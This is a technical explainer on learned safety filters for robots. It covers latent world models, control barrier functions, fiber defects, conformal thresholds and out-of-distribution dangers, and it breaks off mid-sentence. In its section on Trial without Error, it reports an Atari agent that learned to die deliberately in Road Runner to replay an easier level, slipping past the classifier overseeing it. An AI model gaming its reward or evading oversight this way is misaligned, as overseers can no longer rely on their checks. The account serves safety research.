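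The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed sideways movements and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end. A rule setting a minimum distance from the bag could not have distinguished these cases.

Nakamura and colleagues then replayed one unsafe lift with new bags. The filter was trained on red Skittles bags, but it also prevented spills from green and purple ones, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. A robot with weak brakes has the same problem if its filter uses values computed for strong brakes.

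### Switching or correcting

This filter either accepts an action or replaces it entirely. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a paper on a robot hand, contrasts such abrupt switching with filters that steer the task policy as little as possible. An arm under a switching filter may keep the sweets in the bag but never lift the bag, because the fallback policy does not work toward completing the task.

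The alternative is to look for the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. *Control barrier functions* are a standard tool for this. Such a function is positive on a set of safe states, and from each of these states some action keeps it from falling by more than a fixed proportion in one step. The exact safety value qualifies, because the best action never lowers it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use a learned version. Let Q(z, a) be the estimated safety value after action a. Their filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

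$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \alpha\,\bigl(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\bigr)$$

where a_safe is the fallback policy's action, ε is a small allowance for errors and α is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose ε = 0, α = 0.9 and the fallback action has a value of 1. A sharp pull on the bag has a value of 0.2, a gentle pull 0.7 and a slide along the table 0.92. A switching filter with a threshold of 0.1 allows the sharp pull and may have to stop the arm one step later. The correcting filter requires a value of at least 0.9, so it lets the arm slide the bag instead.

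This only works if Q distinguishes the three actions. Training a classifier to give yes/no answers doesn't push it to give a bag that is about to tip a lower margin than one lying flat, since both are safe. The classifier tends to output nearly the same high number for all safe latents and drop suddenly at the boundary, so the safety value does too. If all three actions have a value of about 0.99, the correcting filter also allows the sharp pull and can intervene only at the last moment.

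Nakamura and colleagues prove a result that relates the steepness of the two functions. A function's *Lipschitz constant* L is the most it can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If the dynamics f have constant L_f and γL_f is below 1, then

$$L_V \;\le\; L_h \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

A gently sloping margin therefore guarantees a gently sloping value, but the theorem does not show that a steep margin always produces a steep value. The theorem also requires a strict condition. With γ = 0.995, the setting in the robot experiments, two nearby states can move apart by at most about 0.5% per step. This condition easily fails when a gripper just catches or just misses the bag. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for latents and treat the theorem as a motivation for smoother margins.

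### Two changes to the training

To smooth the margin, Nakamura and colleagues add a *gradient penalty*. During training, they pick a safe latent and a failed one, choose a random point ẑ on the straight line between them, and add a penalty proportional to

$$\left(\|\nabla h(\hat{z})\| - \beta\right)^2$$

Here ‖∇h‖ is the slope of the margin at that point and β is a small target slope. Another term pushes the average margins of safe and failed latents apart. The original yes/no penalty remains, with m set to zero, because only it keeps the boundary at h = 0. These terms all use the same labels as before, so nobody has to judge how close each image is to a spill.

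The researchers' other change was to let the task policy choose the actions in half of the imagined futures. If the futures only followed the fallback policy, the network would rarely encounter the actions a task policy would take, such as dragging the bag, even though it has to evaluate those actions when the robot is running.

They tested the gradient penalty on a simulated car with two obstacles. On average, it reduced the largest single-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate. With the penalty, the correcting filter's average intervention was 45% smaller than the switching filter's, compared with 13% smaller without it. The 45% is the paper's headline result, but part of that gap exists because the penalty made the switching filter's interventions larger. The penalty reduced the correcting filter's own average intervention from 1.3 to 1.1,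 or about 15%. With either filter, the car avoided the obstacles in 100% of runs with the penalty and 97% without it, compared with 41% when there was no filter.

The results with the real bag of sweets are more convincing. The researchers ran the arm 20 times from each of three starting positions. The task policy spilled sweets in every run from the first position, in none from the second, and in most from the third. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm lifted the bag without spilling.

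| Filter | First start | Second start | Third start | Spills in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Correcting, yes/no margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Correcting, smooth margin | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the last one raised the overall success rate, from 38% to 80%. From the third start, the arm still stalled in 60% of runs, partly because the corrections sometimes took it into situations the task policy had not learned to handle. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a filter trained without the task policy's actions made the arm move erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

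Using the task policy in training has a drawback, however. The first latent safety filter protected a person and two policies without retraining. The new one learns with a particular task policy. The researchers assume that this policy does not change during training, and they did not report how well the filter protects other policies.

A correcting filter must also compare many candidate actions quickly. Nakamura and colleagues could evaluate 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds by applying Q directly to the current latent. When they first used the world model to predict each action's result, 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds and 50 exceeded the computer's memory. The faster method may be less accurate. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared both methods for checking a single action and concluded that prediction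 probably works better when the encoder suits the world model, and that Q alone is better otherwise.

### What the method takes for granted

Latent safety filters come with no proof that the robot will stay safe. A formal shield's guarantee holds if its model and labels are correct, but a latent filter's world model, classifier and safety value are all learned approximations.

The training recordings must include failures because, as Nakamura and colleagues note, the filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict. It is easy to spill sweets 150 times, but nobody would collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring someone. The missing right turns made the car's filter too cautious, but missing spills would probably make the robot's filter not cautious enough, because the world model would have no examples of sweets leaving the bag.

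The labels must also match the designer's intent. Yes/no labels don't distinguish one lost sweet from an empty bag, so they give the filter little basis for preferring the smaller spill. The person labelling the images must also be able to see the failure, which would not be possible with a hairline crack in a mug. Even in a simulator, a label can miss part of the intended rule. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a ball that had to avoid walls and a block. Their training labels counted contacts while the ball was braking but not during the pushes before braking, so some collisions were labelled safe. They corrected the labels only for the evaluation.

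The imagined futures must be accurate, but they can be wrong even in familiar conditions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a filter of the 2025 design for a simulated arm that had to carry a globe past a vase, using data that included 1,286 failures. In one example with no deliberate change to the conditions, the filter still intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Unfamiliar situations can make such errors worse.

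A world model can also be right about what usually happens and still lead to a bad decision. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't observe. Suppose the egg flips in one out of five imagined futures, with V equal to −1 in those and 1 in the others. The average is 0.6, so a filter that uses the average would allow the movement under the threshold of 0.4 that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used for the blocks. Seo and Bajcsy instead search for the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model. They report that this cut the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%.

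Finally, the latent must retain whatever makes the situation dangerous. In the experiment with the ball, the block was visible in the camera images, but the planner's latent hardly changed when Mootz and colleagues moved the block. Training the encoder on the safety task can help. Tabbara and colleagues tested five pre-trained encoders in four simulated environments and found that adjusting them while learning the safety value substantially improved collision avoidance. But the adjustment changes the latents, so the existing world model no longer fits them. The designer has to train a new world model or check actions with Q alone.

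## What happens when a learned representation leaves out what makes a state dangerous?

In the experiment with the ball, a filter that receives only the planner's latent can't distinguish a ball heading for the block from a ball with a clear path. The set of all states that produce the same latent z is called the *fiber* of z:

$$\text{fiber}(z) = \{\, s : E(O(s)) = z \,\}$$

Here O turns the state into an observation and E is the encoder. Suppose the encoder keeps the position of the corridor robot with weak brakes but drops its speed. The fiber of "8.5 m" then contains every state the robot can reach at that mark, with speeds of, say, 0 to 2 m/s.

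The policy proposes to coast for half a second. At 1 m/s, the robot will then have 1 m left and need 0.5 m to stop, so coasting is safe. At 1.5 m/s, it will have 0.75 m left and need about 1.1 m, so it will hit the wall, although braking at once would have saved it. The filter receives the same latent and proposed action in both cases, so it will either let the faster robot hit the wall or needlessly stop the slower one from coasting.

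The example generalizes to any latent filter, because such a filter is a function of the latent and the action. If an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another with the same latent, the filter gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that the argument covers safety values computed on predicted latents, latent control barrier functions and monitors that check the world model's errors. Training a better classifier on the same latent doesn't help.

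A different encoder may help, but only if the sensors recorded what distinguishes the dangerous states from the safe ones, because every encoder maps identical observations to identical latents. A new encoder could recover the block, which is in the images, but not the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot and cold.

The filter can still be safe if it intervenes whenever any state with the current latent is dangerous. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define a latent safe set this way, as the latents that no unsafe state maps to. In the corridor, a robot at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop, so only positions up to the 8 m mark belong to the set. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s could safely go much further, but the filter has to stop it there too.

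### How training can discard the danger

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a world model can predict well and still leave out something important. They study world models that learn to predict the next latent without reconstructing the image. Such a model could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent, so training usually includes a penalty that keeps the latents spread out. The penalty here, SIGReg, pushes them towards a standard bell curve.

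We can follow the proof with a state made of two numbers, p and q:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + a_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 1.2\,q_t + a_t$$

Without control, p shrinks towards zero and q grows without limit, so a controller has to monitor q. If the encoder keeps p and drops q, the rule z′ = 0.5z + a predicts every latent perfectly. If the values of p in the data follow a bell curve, the encoder can also satisfy the penalty just by rescaling them. The training loss is then at its minimum even though the latent contains no information about q.

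Toso and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. They designed a controller from each model's latent dynamics near the upright position. With standard training, the controller failed to balance the pole in all ten trials. However, two planners that searched for action sequences and replanned repeatedly succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the same models. The latents must therefore have retained some information about the falling pole, even though the first controller could not use it.

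Their remedy is to have a second network infer the actions from the first and last latents of a short sequence. If different actions lead to different final states, the latents must differ too, or the network can't recover the actions. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that reconstructing the actions perfectly requires the encoder to keep every direction in which actions can move the state within the sequence. With this addition, the first controller balanced the pole in all ten trials. In another test, a simulated two-legged walker covered 9.2 m on average, compared with less than 1 m under the standard training.

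This remedy preserves information about what the agent's actions can change. The ball can't move the block, so representing the block does little to help reconstruct the pushes. That is probably why the planner's latent in the ball experiment omitted the block, even though Mootz, Amani and Akhavian had trained that world model with the same remedy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, treats sufficiency for a task and sufficiency for safety as separate requirements, because a latent may meet only the first.

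### A failure that no monitor can detect

A designer might hope to notice missing information while the agent is running, for example because the world model starts to predict badly. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which this is impossible. Its state has a visible coordinate x and a hidden coordinate y, which change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - d\,y$$

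The encoder keeps only x, so z = x. The constant d is the damping of y. If d is negative, y grows faster the larger it gets, much as an overheating battery can heat itself further. True safety depends on both coordinates:

$$h = 1 - x - 0.5\,y$$

Suppose d = −1, the policy does nothing, and x starts at 0. In one run, y starts at 0 and stays there. In another, y starts at 0.1.

| Time | Latent in both runs | h if y starts at 0 | h if y starts at 0.1 |
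|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −19 |

The latent model predicts that z changes at the rate a. This is true in both runs, so the prediction error is always zero. Both runs also have the same history of latents and actions, so any monitor that uses only this history gives the same result for the safe run and the failing one. An agent that knew y could bring it down by making x negative, but the latent doesn't show when to do so.

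The example also rules out a cautious guarantee. To be cautious, a safety margin computed from the latent could not exceed the true margin of any state the agent can reach on that fiber. The values in the last column keep falling, so no number is low enough. Lutkus and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because every fiber contains an unsafe state and their latent safe set is empty.

The impossibility depends on three properties of y: it does not affect the latent, it grows without limit, and safety keeps falling as it grows. If y also affected x slightly, the agent could infer y from unexplained movements of the latent, although a very weak effect would be hard to distinguish from noise. If d were positive, y would stay within limits. If the effect of y on safety levelled off, lowering h by at most 0.5, the designer could subtract 0.5 from the margin in advance and still guarantee safety.

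Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian give a more familiar example with the cart and pole. The cart must not run off either end of a 4 m track, but the encoder drops the cart's position and speed and keeps the pole's angle and angular speed. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle and the latents were identical throughout, but the cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other.

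### When a guarantee survives with a margin

Most hidden information is less harmful than y. To measure its effect, the researchers choose a reference state on each fiber and ask how much lower safety can be elsewhere on the same fiber. The largest drop is the *fiber defect*:

$$D(z) = \max_{s \,\in\, \text{fiber}(z)} \bigl(h(s_{\text{ref}}) - h(s)\bigr)$$

Only reachable states count. (The exact definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where the drop has no largest value.) In the corridor, we can measure safety by the safety value V. A robot at 8.5 m has V = 1.5 when standing still and V = −0.5 when moving at 2 m/s. With the standing robot as the reference, the defect is 2. It is finite because the robot has a top speed.

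In the system with x and y, suppose x stays at 0.5, the damping d is 0.8, and y starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The damping keeps y from exceeding 0.8. h is 0.5 at the reference point y = 0 and 0.1 at the worst point, so the defect is 0.4. A filter that computes 1 − x from the latent gives a margin of 0.5, but the true margin can be as low as 0.1.

With less damping, y settles at a higher level. It approaches 1 at d = 0.5 and 2 at d = 0.25, so the true margin approaches 0 and −0.5 respectively. The filter's margin is 0.5 in both cases. The defect therefore depends on how the missing information changes over time as well as on what is missing.

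The latent model may also be wrong, which requires a further margin. Let φ(z) be the margin computed from the latent, γ the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the latent, and L the steepness of φ. The filter keeps φ from falling faster than at the rate αφ according to its model. Lutkus and colleagues had already shown that the model error then costs at most Lγ/α. The 2026 result adds the fiber defect. If φ starts no lower than −Lγ/α, then at all later times

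$$h(s_t) \;\ge\; \phi(z_t) - D(z_t) \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D_{\max}\right)$$

where D_max is the largest defect of any fiber the agent can reach. The designer must also make sure that φ(z) never exceeds the true margin of the reference state.

This lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays safe. The designer has to make the filter stricter by the bound's magnitude. With L = 1, γ = 0.2, α = 4 and a largest defect of 0.4, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.4, so the filter would have to hold φ at 0.45 or above instead of 0. The designer then has to check again that the agent can always satisfy the stricter rule.

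For linear systems, the researchers give an exact condition for a finite margin to exist, provided that the part of the state the latent reveals stays bounded and a few other conditions hold. True safety must not depend on any direction that is invisible in the latent and along which the state grows. A designer with a linear model of the robot can check this condition before training a policy.

They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, each of which compressed four numbers into two. Half were also trained to make the cart's position easy to recover. This reduced the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where h is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end. The latent model's error did not reflect the improvement. It averaged 1.29 for the encoders with this extra task and 0.96 for the others.

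With both margins applied, some part of the track remained usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with the additional task and for none of the 29 others. The researchers had excluded one encoder whose cart left the track, and the other 59 all kept the cart on it, so the result doesn't mean that the plain encoders drove badly. The estimates are not a certificate, because they come from samples of the true state, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

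### Dangers that cameras do not show

A designer can train an encoder differently if it drops the block, but with a pan of hot wax, an ordinary camera may never have recorded the heat that makes it dangerous. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study two forms of this problem. In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't reveal whether the agent is breaking the rule now. In a *prediction gap*, the failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations don't reveal that it is coming.

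The experiment on the estimation gap used a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A latent safety filter that learned from both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that learned from colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

Such a filter failed in a simulation where a vehicle started on a hot area and had to leave before it overheated. In the colour images, the vehicle looked burnt only after it had left. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter drove it out in time.

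To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the observation removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. For the wax, the ratio was 0.22 with colour images and 0.80 with infrared. The plain accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, probably because most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, accuracy with colour images fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

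To avoid the cost of putting an infrared camera on every robot, the researchers then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reproduce the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary on average and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The filter apparently learned from the additional training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the colour images still didn't show the temperature, and the estimated ratio remained low at 0.15.

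For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Colour images clearly show rice on the plate, so the ratio for spills in progress was 0.96. But before the first grain falls, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model with colour images assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A second model, which also received data from a touch sensor on the arm's finger, made this mistake only once.

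### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

Failure probabilities that are too low are less harmful if the filter also uses a low threshold. *Conformal calibration* is a way to choose that threshold from examples. The designer collects n actions that led to failure and that played no part in training, and computes the filter's danger score for each. For a tolerated miss rate δ, the threshold τ is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

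$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The filter refuses every action that scores τ or higher.

The filter can accept a new dangerous action only if the action's score ranks among the lowest k of all n + 1 scores. If the score is equally likely to take any place in that ranking, the chance of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. For the rice, Kim and colleagues had 50 recorded spills and tolerated a miss rate of 12%, so k = 6 and the chance of accepting a new spill is at most 6/51, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.02 for the model with colour images and 0.24 for the one with touch.

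With these thresholds, both filters let the arm spill rice from a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials, while the one using only colour images allowed it in 18%. Calibration had corrected the second filter's tendency to overestimate safety, but it also made that filter refuse most safe movements.

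The bound on misses holds even for a useless score. If the score were a random number, the filter could still meet a miss rate of 2% by refusing about 98% of all actions, safe or not. The information in the latent determines how many safe actions the filter can accept at a given miss rate.

The argument about ranks requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. The scores are exchangeable if the designer fixes the encoder and the scoring function first, then draws the calibration examples and the new case independently from the same source. Robot data often violate this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that successive measurements are correlated, and that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings change the data over time.

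The robot's own behaviour can also change the data. If people step aside for a fast robot, recordings made with a slow one don't represent what the fast one will encounter. According to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), every policy update breaks exchangeability in such settings. The paper's method widens the safety distance in proportion to how much the policy has changed. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its own filter and suggests switching to a more conservative filter when the robot's inferences are unreliable. Cao and Bansal instead adjust how cautious their filter is based on the prediction errors observed during operation.

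### Counting the safe actions that a filter must refuse

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which is rarely available for a camera-based robot. The defect is also too crude for yes/no labels, because a single fiber with both labels raises it to its maximum of 1. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore propose a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or dangerous.

Real latents consist of many decimal numbers, so two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent. The researchers group similar latents and similar actions into *cells* and imagine a filter that makes one decision per cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous transition. Here is a small example with four cells:

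| Cell | Safe transitions | Dangerous transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |
| D | 20 | 0 |

Cells B and C contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.40. A filter that accepts no dangerous transition in these data has to refuse both cells, including those 40 safe transitions. It doesn't have to refuse any other cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

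If the designer tolerates some misses, the filter can refuse far fewer safe transitions. A filter that refuses only cell C accepts two of the ten dangerous transitions but refuses only 10% of the safe ones. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent, so comparisons between latents are meaningful only when their cells are equally fine. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within one cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

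### Three places to put the safety labels

The researchers used the overlap to compare three designs of latent safety filter in the ball experiment. The ball has to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. Each action consists of five pushes, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards.

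In one design, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier uses the planner's latent. In another, the world model also learns to predict the labels, so the planner and the filter could share its latent. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder that learns to identify safe actions from the images and labels. Mani and colleagues likewise trained their steps-to-cost model separately from the policy.

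All three filters used the same kind of classifier and were calibrated to a miss rate of 2%. The researchers also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separates a pair if it classifies both scenes correctly.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
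|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The filters accepted nearly the same share of hazards overall, as calibration is meant to ensure. But the filter on the planner latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The conformal bound applies to the average over all hazards, so good performance near the walls can offset poor performance near the block. In every scene pair, this filter gave the same output for both scenes. It refused the action in 484 pairs and accepted it in the other 116. In each of those 116 pairs, the ball would have hit the block in one of the two scenes.

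Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little. The separate encoder represented the block much better, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions. This advantage depended on the tolerated miss rate, and at 20% all three filters rejected about 4% of safe actions. At 2%, a classifier given the true positions of the ball and block rejected 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier with the separate encoder. These figures therefore compare particular trained classifiers, not the best filter each representation would allow.

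Finally, the researchers ran the same planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The rate of goals reached is calculated over the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the contact rate is calculated over all 150.

| Filter | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
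| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer contacts, but the ball hit a wall more often than with the other two designs. The other two filters stopped the planner before it reached the goal in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, so the ball probably had fewer chances to hit anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter with the true state let the planner reach slightly more goals with half as many wall contacts. If hitting a wall were as harmful as hitting the block, the jointly trained latent would have been the safest of the three designs, though the planner also reached the fewest goals with it.

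The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the separate encoder in these runs used the classifier trained with it, which refused 19% of safe actions in the recordings instead of 16%. The calibration examples came from random pushes, so the 2% bound doesn't formally cover the actions the planner proposes. The researchers used one environment and one world model, and trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each. Joint training might work better with a different weighting of the safety labels.

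## Do agents recognise dangers that were missing from their training?

The filters in the ball experiment learned from recordings of everything the ball could hit. A household robot will eventually meet a danger that was missing from its training. For example, it might find an open shaft in the floor of a house where it has only had to avoid vases and wet patches. No label or rule covers shafts, but the robot might still avoid this one because it resembles a known danger, or because the robot keeps away from anything unfamiliar.

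### A reward that leaves out lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues described this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt paths. The designer doesn't think of lava, because none of the training maps contains any. If the robot later works somewhere with lava, the reward includes no penalty for crossing it.

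Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as the last word. Suppose the reward gives each kind of ground a weight. If w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote, M̃ for the training maps and w for the weights that would express what the designer really wants, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\; P(w)$$

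P(w) is the prior probability of w. The other factor is high if a robot that follows w̃ on the training maps scores well under w. Without lava on those maps, the lava weight in w doesn't affect the score, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before.

In the lava grid at the beginning, the straight route earned 46 and the detour 40. If the robot considers lava weights of 0 and −10 equally likely, the straight route is worth either 46 or 36, with an average of 41. A robot that maximises the average therefore still walks through the lava. A robot that compares routes by their worst plausible value takes the detour, because 40 is more than 36.

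This caution only works if the robot's description of the ground distinguishes lava from other terrain. If the description counts lava as a dirt path, the robot gives lava the weight of a path and has no reason to doubt that weight. The caution also applies to everything else the designer forgot, so the robot would avoid a harmless new rug.

### A person who blocks the agent

Another early approach relied on a person to recognise the danger. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learning agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the *blocking classifier*, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

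The researchers chose catastrophes that an agent can avert at the last moment. In *Pong*, the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. In *Road Runner*, it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote catches it. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the classifier oversaw them, the agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and deaths in *Road Runner* fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

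An earlier version of the *Road Runner* classifier worked well for 16 million frames before the death rate rose almost to the rate without oversight. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the first level, where it scores more than on the second. The agent had learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, and the classifier didn't block this. Saunders and colleagues think it failed because the position was unusual. They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, so wrong labels were probably part of the problem too.

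The games stayed the same, so this did not fully test the classifier on new layouts. Unfamiliar situations arose only because the agent's play changed or, in *Pong*, because the researchers applied the classifier to other agents. One of those agents had previously learned to seek out the forbidden zone, and the classifier still stopped it every time.

The researchers also tried penalties without blocking, and the catastrophes never stopped. In *Pong*, the agent appears to forget the penalty. Once it avoids the bottom of the screen, it is rarely penalised, and further training overwrites what it learned. An agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter that area about once in 80 episodes. It stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice.

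The person has to see enough attempted catastrophes to teach the classifier what they look like. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

$$\text{human time} = \text{time per frame} \times \frac{\text{frames seen}}{\text{catastrophes seen}} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

In *Pong*, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a person about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and 166 frames per example. An agent that already avoids the catastrophe zone attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days. If a danger doesn't come up while the person is watching, the classifier gets no examples of it.

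### Known lava in new places

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested agents on lava-grid maps they had never seen, each with one lava cell and one goal. The paper classed entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the highest. After training on 1,000 maps, it still entered the lava on some new ones. The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to average the estimates of an *ensemble* of nine networks, each trained from its own random starting weights. On one new map, a single network would have moved the agent into the lava, but the average of all nine favoured another action. The second was a blocking classifier trained on the agent's own accidents, with no human involved. If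 the classifier rejected an action, the agent tried the next best one.

Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly, including with very few training maps. With more than 100 maps, however, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new maps than the plain DQN, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

The second environment was a simplified version of *CoinRun*, a game in which the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin. The researchers trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Letting the five agents vote, or averaging their policies, did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. In *CoinRun*, the agent jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and cannot change course in the air, whereas in the grid the fatal move comes one step before the lava.

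The researchers then looked for a warning signal that could tell the agent to call for help. They combined the average μ of the five agents' estimates of future reward with their standard deviation σ:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where α and β set the weight of each part. On 1,000 new levels, including σ improved the prediction of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for catastrophes ten steps ahead, or for agents trained on more levels. Disagreement therefore contained some information about danger, but a warning one step before the lava comes too late for an agent that is already in the air. A human who took over at that point couldn't save it either.

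All of these agents had encountered lava during training. An open shaft would have been a new category, and neither environment contained one.

### Counting unfamiliarity as failure

A designer can also use disagreement to keep the agent out of unfamiliar situations. This is harder with a world model, because its predictions may look familiar even when the situation isn't. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a purple failure region. When the world model predicted what would happen as the car drove into the region, its next image showed the car somewhere safe. A safety value learned from such predictions can treat driving into the region as harmless.

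Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks each transition and not just the predicted latent. Several small networks learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent. Each one outputs a probability distribution pₖ, because even a familiar action can have more than one outcome. Their disagreement is

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where K is the number of networks and H measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict whether a fried egg will flip. If both give a 50% chance, the average distribution is exactly as spread out as each network's own, so u = 0. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree about how uncertain it is. If one network is sure that the egg will flip and the other is sure that it won't, the average is still 50%, but each network's own distribution has no spread, so u is as high as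 it can be for two networks. More data would probably settle this disagreement, but it wouldn't make the first egg predictable.

UNISafe treats any transition with u above a threshold ε as a failure by changing the margin to

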